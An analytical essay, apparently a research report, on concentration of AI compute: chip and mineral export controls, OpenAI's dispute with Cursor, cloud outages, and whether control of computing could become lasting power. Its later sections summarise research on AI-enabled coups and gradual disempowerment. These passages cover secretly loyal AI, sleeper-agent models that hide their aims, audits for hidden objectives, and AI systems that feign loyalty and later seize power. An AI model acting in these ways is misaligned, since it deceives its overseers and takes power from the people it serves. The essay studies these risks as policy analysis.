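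This method shows which companies' troubles would reach many partners, but it can miss chokepoints in the stricter sense of irreplaceable suppliers that could stop production by refusing to sell. TSMC has only 27 links between communities in the computing network, though Stanford HAI reports that it fabricates almost every leading AI chip. ASML isn't among the top ten. It sells its most advanced machines to a handful of chipmakers, so it can be indispensable with few links.

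Cen and colleagues also conclude that the network is becoming more concentrated. Inequality between organisations has grown since the end of 2023, and the most active tenth now account for 80% of all links between companies. But the number of equal companies that would produce the same HHI has also risen, which means concentration has fallen by that measure. Inequality and the number of equal companies can both rise when hundreds of small companies join a network while the largest sign more and more deals. Neither trend is much of a guide to market power, because an order for ten chips and an order for a million each count as one link.

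Its coverage is best near the 36 companies where the search began, which partly explains why companies from that list dominate the rankings. The search used English and a San Francisco location, and it couldn't reach private contracts or most paywalled pages. About 80% of the monthly links are each based on a single document. Press reports can also disagree about the same deal. In February 2026, some put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion and others at roughly $20 billion.

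The map is most useful for tracing money. Microsoft invested in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped found the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI has promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Google has supplied and invested in Anthropic for years. A supplier that owns part of its customer has another way to influence that customer, but it would also lose money by ruining it.

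### One owner or many vetoes?

No company or state controls the whole supply chain. Google comes closest among companies. It designs chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, runs a frontier laboratory and has a very large number of users. Faggella's argument about the computing substrate depends on this combination. But Google depends on TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC depends on ASML.

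Several companies and states hold a veto, because each could withhold something essential to AI computing but couldn't supply the rest itself. These vetoes would take effect at different speeds. A cloud company could cut off a developer at once, and the developer would have to find computing capacity elsewhere. That was already difficult in 2026, when Epoch AI reported that rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30%. If ASML stopped selling its chipmaking machines, chipmakers would have no other supplier, but the machines they already owned would keep working until they needed service or parts, and existing data centres would keep running.

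A veto over new chips is still powerful while the industry grows this fast. If the world's compute tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, a developer that got no new chips would end the year with a third of its former share.

The United States is in a stronger position than any company, because it is home to most of the compute, the largest owners of compute and Nvidia. But it can't make frontier chips on the present scale without Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and China could withhold minerals that all four need. An alliance between the United States and those three chipmaking partners is the nearest thing to a substrate monopoly, since every company in the table of layers comes from one of the four. Together they could deny almost anyone new frontier chips, but their governments would first have to agree on whom to cut off, and their companies would lose the sales.

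## Has control of chips and cloud services been used as leverage?

Governments and companies have already used some of this control as leverage. The United States has withheld chips from China since 2022, and China has responded by withholding metals and magnets. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off a programming tool that a competitor had just bought. The damage from a refusal depends mainly on what the buyer can use instead. The seller can keep refusing for longer if it loses less by doing so.

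### A higher price or no supply

A supplier without rivals can charge more or refuse to sell. As with the minerals in a chip, a higher price does little harm when the input is a small share of the final cost. If a manufacturer keeps using the same amount of the input, then

rise in the product's cost = input's share of the cost × rise in the input's price.

Akimitsu derives the same rule for small price changes from the standard theory of costs.

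Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip costs $10,000 to make, sells for $30,000 and contains $1 worth of a rare metal. If the price of the metal rises tenfold, the chip costs $9 more to make, an increase of 0.09%. If the metal's seller refuses to supply it, the manufacturer loses $20,000 of profit on every chip it can't make, while the seller loses only $1 of sales.

When an input is a large part of a buyer's costs, its supplier can do serious harm by raising the price, without refusing to sell to anyone. If chips account for half the cost of a data centre, doubling their price makes the data centre 50% more expensive. Refusing to sell also costs the chipmaker far more than it would with a minor input, because the chipmaker loses the whole price of the chips.

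Because the metal is such a small share of a chip's cost, manufacturers can also protect themselves cheaply against a cut in supply. The metal for a million of these chips costs $1 million, so a manufacturer could easily keep a year's supply in a warehouse. In a partial shortage, it could outbid almost any other buyer, since it would rather pay thousands of dollars for the $1 of metal in each chip than lose the sale. The threat is therefore most serious when the cut is nearly total and outlasts the stocks.

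### American chips in China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The department banned sales of those to China a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. Chinese developers made good use of the chips they could get. In December 2024, for example, DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

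American policy changed in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Commerce Department set in January. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and each chip was subject to a 25% tariff as it passed through the country. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

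This time the Chinese government held the chips back. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). ByteDance and Tencent were each allowed up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

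About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 has about the same top speed as an H100, so on Epoch AI's estimates the stockpile would equal roughly 60% to 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The 600,000 figure could be too high. Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be only $4,000 per chip if they covered the whole stockpile. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the sources exaggerated.

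On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she gave no reason. The halt costs Nvidia little, because $2.4 billion was about 2% of its reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. It also leaves Washington with less to bargain with, since threatening to withhold the H200 puts little pressure on a government that is already rejecting it.

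### Renting what you can't buy

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them abroad. An October 2023 rule stopped exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it didn't clearly cover a foreign data centre that sold computing time to Chinese customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), chip demand then plummeted in China and rose in neighbouring countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

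The United States took three years to close this route. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau issued a rule on remote access to chips (BIS, 2026). It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, which is less than 0.05% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

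National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies to chips a data centre already owns. An operator in Malaysia may therefore need American permission to change customers. The rule counts computing power at one data centre or at several that share work, so a Chinese company might rent smaller amounts from many unconnected operators. That would be enough to answer users' questions but awkward for training a large model.

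The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says the 2023 rule has always covered rentals.

### What the chip controls achieved

The controls have kept China short of computing. CNA reported that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland at the end of October, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Beijing is now causing some of this scarcity itself, because a large release from Hong Kong would presumably bring the price down.

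The controls seem to have limited how much AI China can train and run more than how good its best models are. Chinese developers still had older, rented and smuggled chips, and they had a strong reason to get more out of each one. Epoch AI estimates that China's models lagged by seven months on average, but the controls were already in force during that period, and nobody knows how large the lag would have been without them.

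The controls have not made China dependent on American goodwill, and the evidence on homemade substitutes is mixed. James reported in August that Chinese chips dominated the home market. But the H200 can still do things Chinese chips can't, and CNA, citing Reuters, reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total at list price. Companies with good local alternatives would be unlikely to place such an order. Four years after the first controls, Chinese chipmakers have a protected market, but their chips still lag behind American ones.

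### Gallium and rare earths

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. Akimitsu reports that the price of gallium outside China then rose sharply.

The economic damage from such a ban is limited. Shortly before the ban began, the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete halt to Chinese exports of the two metals would reduce American output by $3.4 billion. That is far more than the metals cost to import, but only about 0.01% of the American economy.

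American buyers also found ways around the December ban, which covered antimony. In the following months, unusually large amounts of antimony oxide arrived in the United States from Thailand and Mexico. Metals were reaching the United States through third countries, just as chips were reaching China. China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce and extended the suspension a year later.

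Rare earths gave China much more leverage. Magnets made from them go into car motors, hard drives and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford shut its Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets, which make up a tiny part of the cost of a car.

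In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up licences and the United States would lift the curbs it had imposed weeks earlier on chip-design software. China announced much broader controls in October and suspended them for a year after Trump met Xi at the end of that month. In return, the United States reduced a tariff and suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

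China's controls are the clearest success for a chokepoint in any of these cases. China got concessions within weeks, whereas the United States has not persuaded Beijing to change any major policy by withholding chips. But China used its controls to bargain and could relax them once it had a deal, while the United States mainly wanted China to have fewer chips. That goal requires it to keep withholding them for years while buyers look for ways around the restrictions.

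### OpenAI and Cursor

Private companies can cut each other off as well. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models from several developers. Most of those models run on their developers' servers, so a developer can withdraw one whenever the contract allows. In August 2026 SpaceX, which had already absorbed the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor.

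OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced on 28 August that the company intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, the latest date the contract allowed, and would give Cursor no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's Twitter had broken a contract with it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke its terms of service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), he had conceded that xAI used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. On this account OpenAI was protecting its property, but whatever its motive, it was also withdrawing a service from a competitor.

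Cursor had substitutes for OpenAI's models from the first day. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its own models in Cursor. Users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts, though not for autocomplete or background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, although he complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", as quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Truell had an incentive to make the loss sound small, and that 5% may still include some of the hardest work.

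Cursor also had its own model, Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot can't switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded, so open weights are a good defence against a supplier's veto but no defence against one's own government. Cursor told two congressional committees that it would look into phasing out Chinese models, according to CNBC, as relayed in UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

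OpenAI never carried out its plan to cut off Cursor's access to its models. On 12 November it extended that access without naming a new deadline, and on 2 December it signed a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family under stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI may have won those protections by threatening to cut off access, but neither company has published them, so outsiders can't judge how valuable they are.

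OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French report, repeats guesses from TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before it sells shares to the public, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic. If the second guess is right, each company controlled something the other wanted, so a cut-off would hurt both.

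### Failures that nobody intended

Accidents give a better idea of what a sudden loss of cloud services would do, because no large provider has deliberately cut off a major part of the economy. Early on 20 October 2025, a database service failed in Amazon's oldest cloud region, in northern Virginia. Amazon found that two automated processes had interfered with each other and left the service's internet address blank. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on the database took about 15 hours to recover fully.

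Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received more than 17 million reports about some 3,500 companies. Snapchat, several British banks and the AI search company Perplexity were among those affected. The reports measure how far the failure spread but give little indication of how much money anyone lost. Some of these companies may not have been Amazon's direct customers. Cen and colleagues point out that a supplier's behaviour affects everyone further down the chain, including organisations that use it only through an intermediary, and a company can easily overlook such indirect dependence.

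A smaller accident in May 2024 did more harm to the customer it affected. Google Cloud deleted the private cloud account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, because an employee had left one setting blank. The fund kept copies in two places, but both belonged to the same account, so both were lost. Members couldn't access their accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered partly because it also kept backups with another provider.

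In both cases the provider's engineers worked urgently to restore the service. A customer whose provider cut it off on purpose would have no such help. Keeping backups elsewhere is cheap, but a frontier developer that rents hundreds of thousands of chips can't keep another set idle in case its provider cuts it off.

### Does using a chokepoint weaken it?

Each refusal to supply chips or cloud services gives the target a reason to find another supplier, so this leverage might weaken with use. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang made a version of this argument when he lobbied for permission to sell H200 chips to China, warning that keeping American chipmakers out would benefit their Chinese competitors. Nvidia stood to profit from those sales. US export controls can't be the only cause of China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, which was a national goal by 2015, long before the controls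 began. But Chinese internet companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, and the controls gave them much less choice. Chinese officials now want these companies to put domestic processors first when they run AI models, even when better American chips are available.

Ending dependence on a supplier can take a very long time, though. In September 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, China held up shipments of rare earths to Japan. Japan paid for new supplies from the Australian company Lynas and, over more than a decade, reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. Yet China still dominates rare-earth refining, and in 2025 it could halt production at a car plant in Chicago.

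One reason is that the owner of a chokepoint can start selling again. Private buyers then return to the cheaper supplies and the new plants close, as gallium plants in Europe and Kazakhstan did when Chinese metal undercut them. In July 2025 the US government guaranteed the American rare-earth miner MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, so that cheap Chinese supplies couldn't bankrupt it. China's refusal of the H200 similarly protects Chinese chipmakers from competition with a better product.

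To become less dependent, the United States is therefore guaranteeing a price, and China is accepting scarcer and more expensive computing. A private company would struggle to bear such costs for years while its rivals bought the cheaper product. Even for governments, the experience with rare earths suggests that a chokepoint in physical production can survive more than a decade of efforts to get around it. If AI advances as fast as MacAskill and his co-author expect, the whole transition to machine intelligence could take less time than that.

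## Could control of computing become lasting control of everything else?

A company or state that can cut off a rival's chips is still far from having the control over human destiny that Faggella expects the owner of the computing substrate to have. Four things would have to happen first. Its lead in computing would have to grow, and it would have to turn its wealth into political power. Everyone else would have to lose their bargaining power, mainly because their work was no longer needed. The resulting control would then have to last.

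If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%. This calculation only illustrates that a story can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. The steps aren't independent, because very fast AI progress would make all of them more likely. People could also lose their bargaining power without any monopoly.

### Does a lead in computing grow?

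Training a frontier model is a large one-time expense, while answering each request costs little. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million. It also reports that OpenAI charged $1 for every 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) its GPT-4o model wrote, which was probably close to the running cost. A company with both of these costs would spend an average of $2.30 per 100,000 tokens if it sold 10 trillion tokens, but $1.13 if it sold ten times as many. At the higher volume, it could undercut a smaller rival and still make a profit. The same model can also write software, edit letters and plan holidays, so its maker can spread the cost of training over many markets.

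Revenue from frontier models seems to have kept pace with training costs so far, which helps to explain why several developers can still afford to compete. Spending on computing for these models has roughly tripled every year, and if customers' spending stayed flat, the market could support fewer and fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra put the market at about $3 billion in 2023. Three years of growth at their rate would multiply training costs by about 30, so the market would have to reach about $90 billion to keep up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annual revenue alone at more than $65 billion.

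Search engines and social networks also began with many competitors and ended with a few giants. Korinek and Vipra find some of the same forces in AI, including economies of scale and users who don't bother to switch. People also join a social network because their friends are on it, but this force is much weaker in AI, where a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when someone else signs up. Conversations with users provide training data, though they aren't the main source of better models. Prices are little help in predicting whether AI will end up with a few giants too. OpenAI cut its price for a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, but the internet giants also lost money for years before their rivals gave up.

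A leader could also deny its rivals computing or investment. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider through its investment in the company, while building competing models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use this position to "strangle OpenAI". But Microsoft gave up its exclusive right in January 2025, and OpenAI now rents computing from several of Microsoft's competitors. In October 2024, OpenAI required new investors, including Nvidia, not to invest in its own rivals.

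AI itself could widen the lead by doing AI research. A developer with a better model in-house can build the next one faster, unless progress gets harder more quickly than the models improve. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of how fast AI would improve once machines did all of this research. He gives a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. A rival that was four months behind would then be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. The estimate is untested, because no company has fully automated its research.

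So far no laboratory has built a lasting lead. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, models from 16 laboratories ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers. The best model would beat the second-best only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding, although this took a great deal of money.

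The lead has kept changing hands since then. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Google took the lead on it in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI in December with GPT-5.2, Google again in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI again in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous best score by about 3.5 points, and each later leader did so by about one point or less, while the uncertainty range for each score spans at least ten points. Some of these changes may therefore be noise, but they don't suggest that either company was pulling far ahead.

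Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind either. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 152 in April, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch AI's previous estimate of the average lag was three months, so the gap has widened slightly.

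The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Developers can train models to do well on famous public tests, so the lag in ordinary work may be longer than the index suggests. Even so, Cloutier and colleagues judged in August that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

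All this is good evidence against a monopoly over models, but much weaker evidence against one over computing. A downloaded model is useless without chips, and their owners can refuse to run it. Developers can also stop publishing their models' weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026.

Competing chip designs weaken Nvidia's position but do not spread ownership of computing more widely. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common AI chips, in early 2024. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have since reduced their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips. But these three companies already own much of the world's AI compute, and TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, whoever designs them.

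The data therefore support part of the first step. Economies of scale exist, and the largest owners' share of the world's compute has risen. But several developers are still at the frontier, and the claim that one will eventually pull far ahead of the rest relies on reasoning about automated research rather than on data.

### Can an economic lead become political power?

A company might take over a country without breaking any law. Davidson and colleagues mention that a company with a monopoly on advanced AI could outgrow the state, though they don't say how likely this is. Suppose the company produces 1% of the country's output and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. After about 12 years it would produce half of the country's output, and it could buy whatever it wanted.

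In those 12 years the government could tax the company, break it up or seize it. The East India Company, a British trading firm, is perhaps the closest historical case. By the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with a private army of more than 200,000 men. Even so, the British government took over its territory in 1858, after many of its Indian soldiers rebelled. The East India Company had expanded where the existing state was weak, whereas an AI company today has no army and its data centres stand on the territory of strong states.

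*AI-Enabled Coups* is mostly about how someone could get around that obstacle. A company's executives, a head of state or senior officers could plot a coup with far fewer supporters than in the past, because computing could take the place of people. Davidson and colleagues start from a forecast that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by 2030. That is 57 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and OpenAI would reach it in three years if its computing kept quadrupling every year.

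Estimates of how much a human brain computes range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI could match a skilled person using as much computing as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion artificial workers. The calculation is very uncertain, but even the low end is close to the number of people on active duty in the American armed forces.

Machines could also be more obedient than people. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but its members voted against the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Davidson and colleagues fear that robots would carry out such orders without hesitation. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival hurries to replace its soldiers with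 robots. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first. When the two conflict, some of the robots obey an illegal order from a head of state who might not have been planning a coup when the army bought them.

An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that do his company's research to make the next generation serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Each generation would then build the same loyalty into the next, and an army might eventually buy one of these systems. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but the deception is still basic and easy to detect. A secretly loyal system would have to further that person's interests in many different situations without revealing its loyalty. Building one today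 would take so much technical work that the staff would probably notice, so the danger depends on machines replacing those staff first.

The strongest systems might also be available to only a few people. Companies already use new models in-house for months before general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and they have good reasons to restrict a model that can break into computers. An executive or a president could insist on unrestricted access, and once machines did the research, few other people would need that access. Such a leader could use the systems to hack an army's robots, design new weapons or find legal ways to weaken the courts, without needing employees who might object. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

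They propose different safeguards for each danger, and all of them have weaknesses:

| Danger | Main safeguards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Train AI to obey the law; divide control of military AI among several officials | In a constitutional crisis, people disagree about what the law requires |
| Hidden loyalty | Show independent auditors the training data and code; divide development among several teams; build military AI with systems from several developers | The leading developer's AI may hide a loyalty better than the auditors' AI can find it |
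| Exclusive access | Give auditors, staff and legislators access too; disclose who uses AI, for what and with how much computing | Sharing the ability to hack or design weapons creates other dangers |

One experiment offers some support for audits. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Access to training data may therefore matter a great deal, but a company could refuse it by citing trade secrets or national security.

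A determined leader could also remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can't change a contract alone, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also think that many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. This is a reasonable argument for making coups harder, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would stop someone who had planned a coup from the start.

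Their case also depends on how many frontier developers there are. If several are about equally good, they can check one another's systems, and no group has the strongest AI to itself. Davidson and colleagues expect the number to fall because of rising costs, automated research or a government merger of the leading projects. They concede that it has recently been rising. Among the most expensive models in one of Epoch AI's datasets, four groups produced those from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty produced the later ones.

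They call the risk of such a coup "alarmingly high" but give no probability, and they do not say how many leaders would want to seize power. Such a coup would require AI well beyond today's and, for two of the three routes, governments or armies that rely on it heavily.

Control of computing matters less to these coups than it first appears. A president whose robots put him above the law doesn't need to own a data centre. He already has legal authority, a police force and an army, while a company executive would have to overcome all three. If AI does make coups easier, the government may take control of the computers before their owner can use them to seize power. For the second step of the argument, history supports the claim that rulers need other people's cooperation, and experiments show that a model can hide an objective, but the rest is reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

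### What happens when nobody needs people's work?

People could lose power along with their jobs even if nobody plans a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they can't function without them. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they get mainly by doing work that companies need.

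If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its staff will lose to one that doesn't. Workers then stop earning wages, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits instead. Companies and governments both have less reason to care what the public wants. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. All of this can happen without anyone intending it, because each decision makes sense to the person making it.

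In the milder version of this future, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think power might pass both to the owners of AI systems and to the systems themselves, which would make more and more of the decisions.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect clearer winners. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first, most companies stop hiring because that is easier than firing people. They lay off their junior staff when a recession gives them an excuse, then replace managers too as AI improves. Some boards eventually replace the chief executive. Whoever owns the AI and other capital then has little economic reason to invest in ordinary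 people.

The two works also differ about remedies. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that help people work instead of replacing them, and eventually to give each person AI that serves them. They would also strengthen democratic institutions before the pressure grows. Kulveit and colleagues offer some ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. They think that even AI that does exactly what its designers intend would not be enough to stop it.

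Most people could lose power even without a monopoly over computing. Companies could still replace their workers if data centres had a thousand competing owners, and competition would probably make this happen sooner. Concentrated ownership would affect how many people gained the power that others lost.

Labour's share of income has stayed steady, which shows that earlier machines didn't take away people's bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over particular tasks, whereas AI may take over nearly all mental work. Drago and Laine cite an economic model by Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as machines become able to do everything. In another version of the model, machines remain unable to do some tasks, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Much therefore depends on whether any valuable work remains that only people can do. Korinek and Vipra cite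 a much lower estimate of AI's impact by Daron Acemoglu, who expects generative AI to add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade. If he is right, hardly anyone would lose bargaining power.

People who lose their wages don't always lose their influence. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote and own property. The argument's supporters could answer that pensioners live in states that still need younger people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. No state has yet been able to do without all of these people, so there is no precedent for what would happen to voters in one that could.

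### Is AI income like oil income?

Drago and Laine look for evidence in countries that depend on natural resources for income. A government that taxes its citizens' work has an interest in their education and health and has to persuade them to pay, while one that sells oil can neglect them and still be rich. They argue that if most public revenue came from a few AI companies, governments everywhere would be tempted to neglect their citizens too.

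Political scientists have studied this "resource curse" for decades. Michael Ross, whose 2015 review Davidson and colleagues cite, concluded that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power for longer and to increase some kinds of corruption. In a 2011 study, however, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and started to keep most of the income.

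If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who receives the income from AI. At present, companies receive it and share it with their investors and staff. A government that owned the main AI companies, or depended on taxes from two or three of them, would be much more like an oil state.

The best-known exceptions are countries that had working institutions before they became rich. Norway was an established democracy when it found its first large oil field in 1969, and it remains one. Botswana discovered its main diamond deposits soon after independence in 1966. It has held competitive elections ever since, and the party that had always governed accepted defeat in 2024. These cases are encouraging for democracies with large AI industries, but established democracies can still fail. Venezuela had been a democracy for four decades when it elected Hugo Chávez in 1998, and oil money then helped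 him build an increasingly authoritarian government.

Some oil states also treat their citizens generously. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Its rulers feared a revolt, even though they didn't need their subjects' taxes. Saudis got money but no vote on who governed them, much as people would in the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

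AI income could be worse for citizens than oil income because it might need even fewer workers. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike, cut production by more than two-thirds and helped to bring down the shah. A government funded by fully automated data centres would not face such a strike. The evidence on oil, though disputed, shows that the source of a government's income can affect how it treats its people, but nobody has data on a country whose income needs almost no human work.

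### Could anyone undo it?

The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth. A ruler who replaced his generals and ministers with loyal machines would be rid of the people most likely to overthrow him. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems could keep pursuing his goals far into the future, even after his death.

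Svolik's figures give good reason to think that such a regime could outlast ordinary dictatorships. But we can't conclude from them that it would last for ever, and the rest of this step is conjecture. A popular revolt would be hardest where machines had already replaced the police and the army, because there would be no officers or soldiers who could be persuaded to disobey orders. Where people still did that work, protesters could hope for the kind of reluctance that helped to save South Korea's parliament.

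A company would be easier to stop than a government. Data centres are large buildings that need a lot of electricity, and a government can send in the police or cut off the power. The government would find it harder to use what it had seized. When Iran took over its British-owned oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left and a boycott reduced exports to almost nothing. An AI company's engineers could also refuse to help, or delete the weights of its models. But a government that only wanted to end the company's control could leave the machines switched off.

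Nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so the US government could seize far more of it than any other government could. That is a check on American companies, but it offers no protection if the US government abuses its power. Other countries would then have to rely on sabotage, war or the threat of them. Davidson and colleagues think foreign powers could prevent permanent rule if the plotters controlled only one state. However, governments might agree to leave one another alone.

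Suppliers could weaken an owner of computing without attacking anything. If chipmakers refused to sell it new chips, a company with 90% of the world's AI compute would have only 10% after two years, assuming the world's total kept growing at its 2025 rate. This would work only if the owner couldn't seize the chip factories or bribe any of the suppliers. It might also be too slow, because Davidson estimates that a developer with fully automated research could make three years' progress in four months with the chips it already had.

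To undo the gradual loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would have to reverse a very large number of separate business decisions rather than overthrow anyone. Any company that went back to human workers would be at a disadvantage against those that didn't. Laws could force all the companies in a country to change together, but only if voters still had enough influence to get them passed. Even then, rivals abroad would gain an advantage.

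Finally, a ruler who took power in a coup could lose it to the AI systems the plotters relied on. Davidson and colleagues expect that systems only pretending to be loyal might let the coup succeed and later seize power themselves. Other people would not regain control when the ruler lost it.

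## Does guarding against one risk make the other worse?

Merging AI developers would leave fewer of them to race but give each remaining developer more power. Splitting them up would do the opposite. If governments could change only the number of developers, reducing either risk would increase the other.

The trade-off between the two risks is loose because they arise in different parts of the industry. Companies race mainly to build better models, while the closest things to monopolies are in chips and chipmaking tools. Both problems are already substantial, so worsening one doesn't automatically ease the other.

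### When more firms share the same resources

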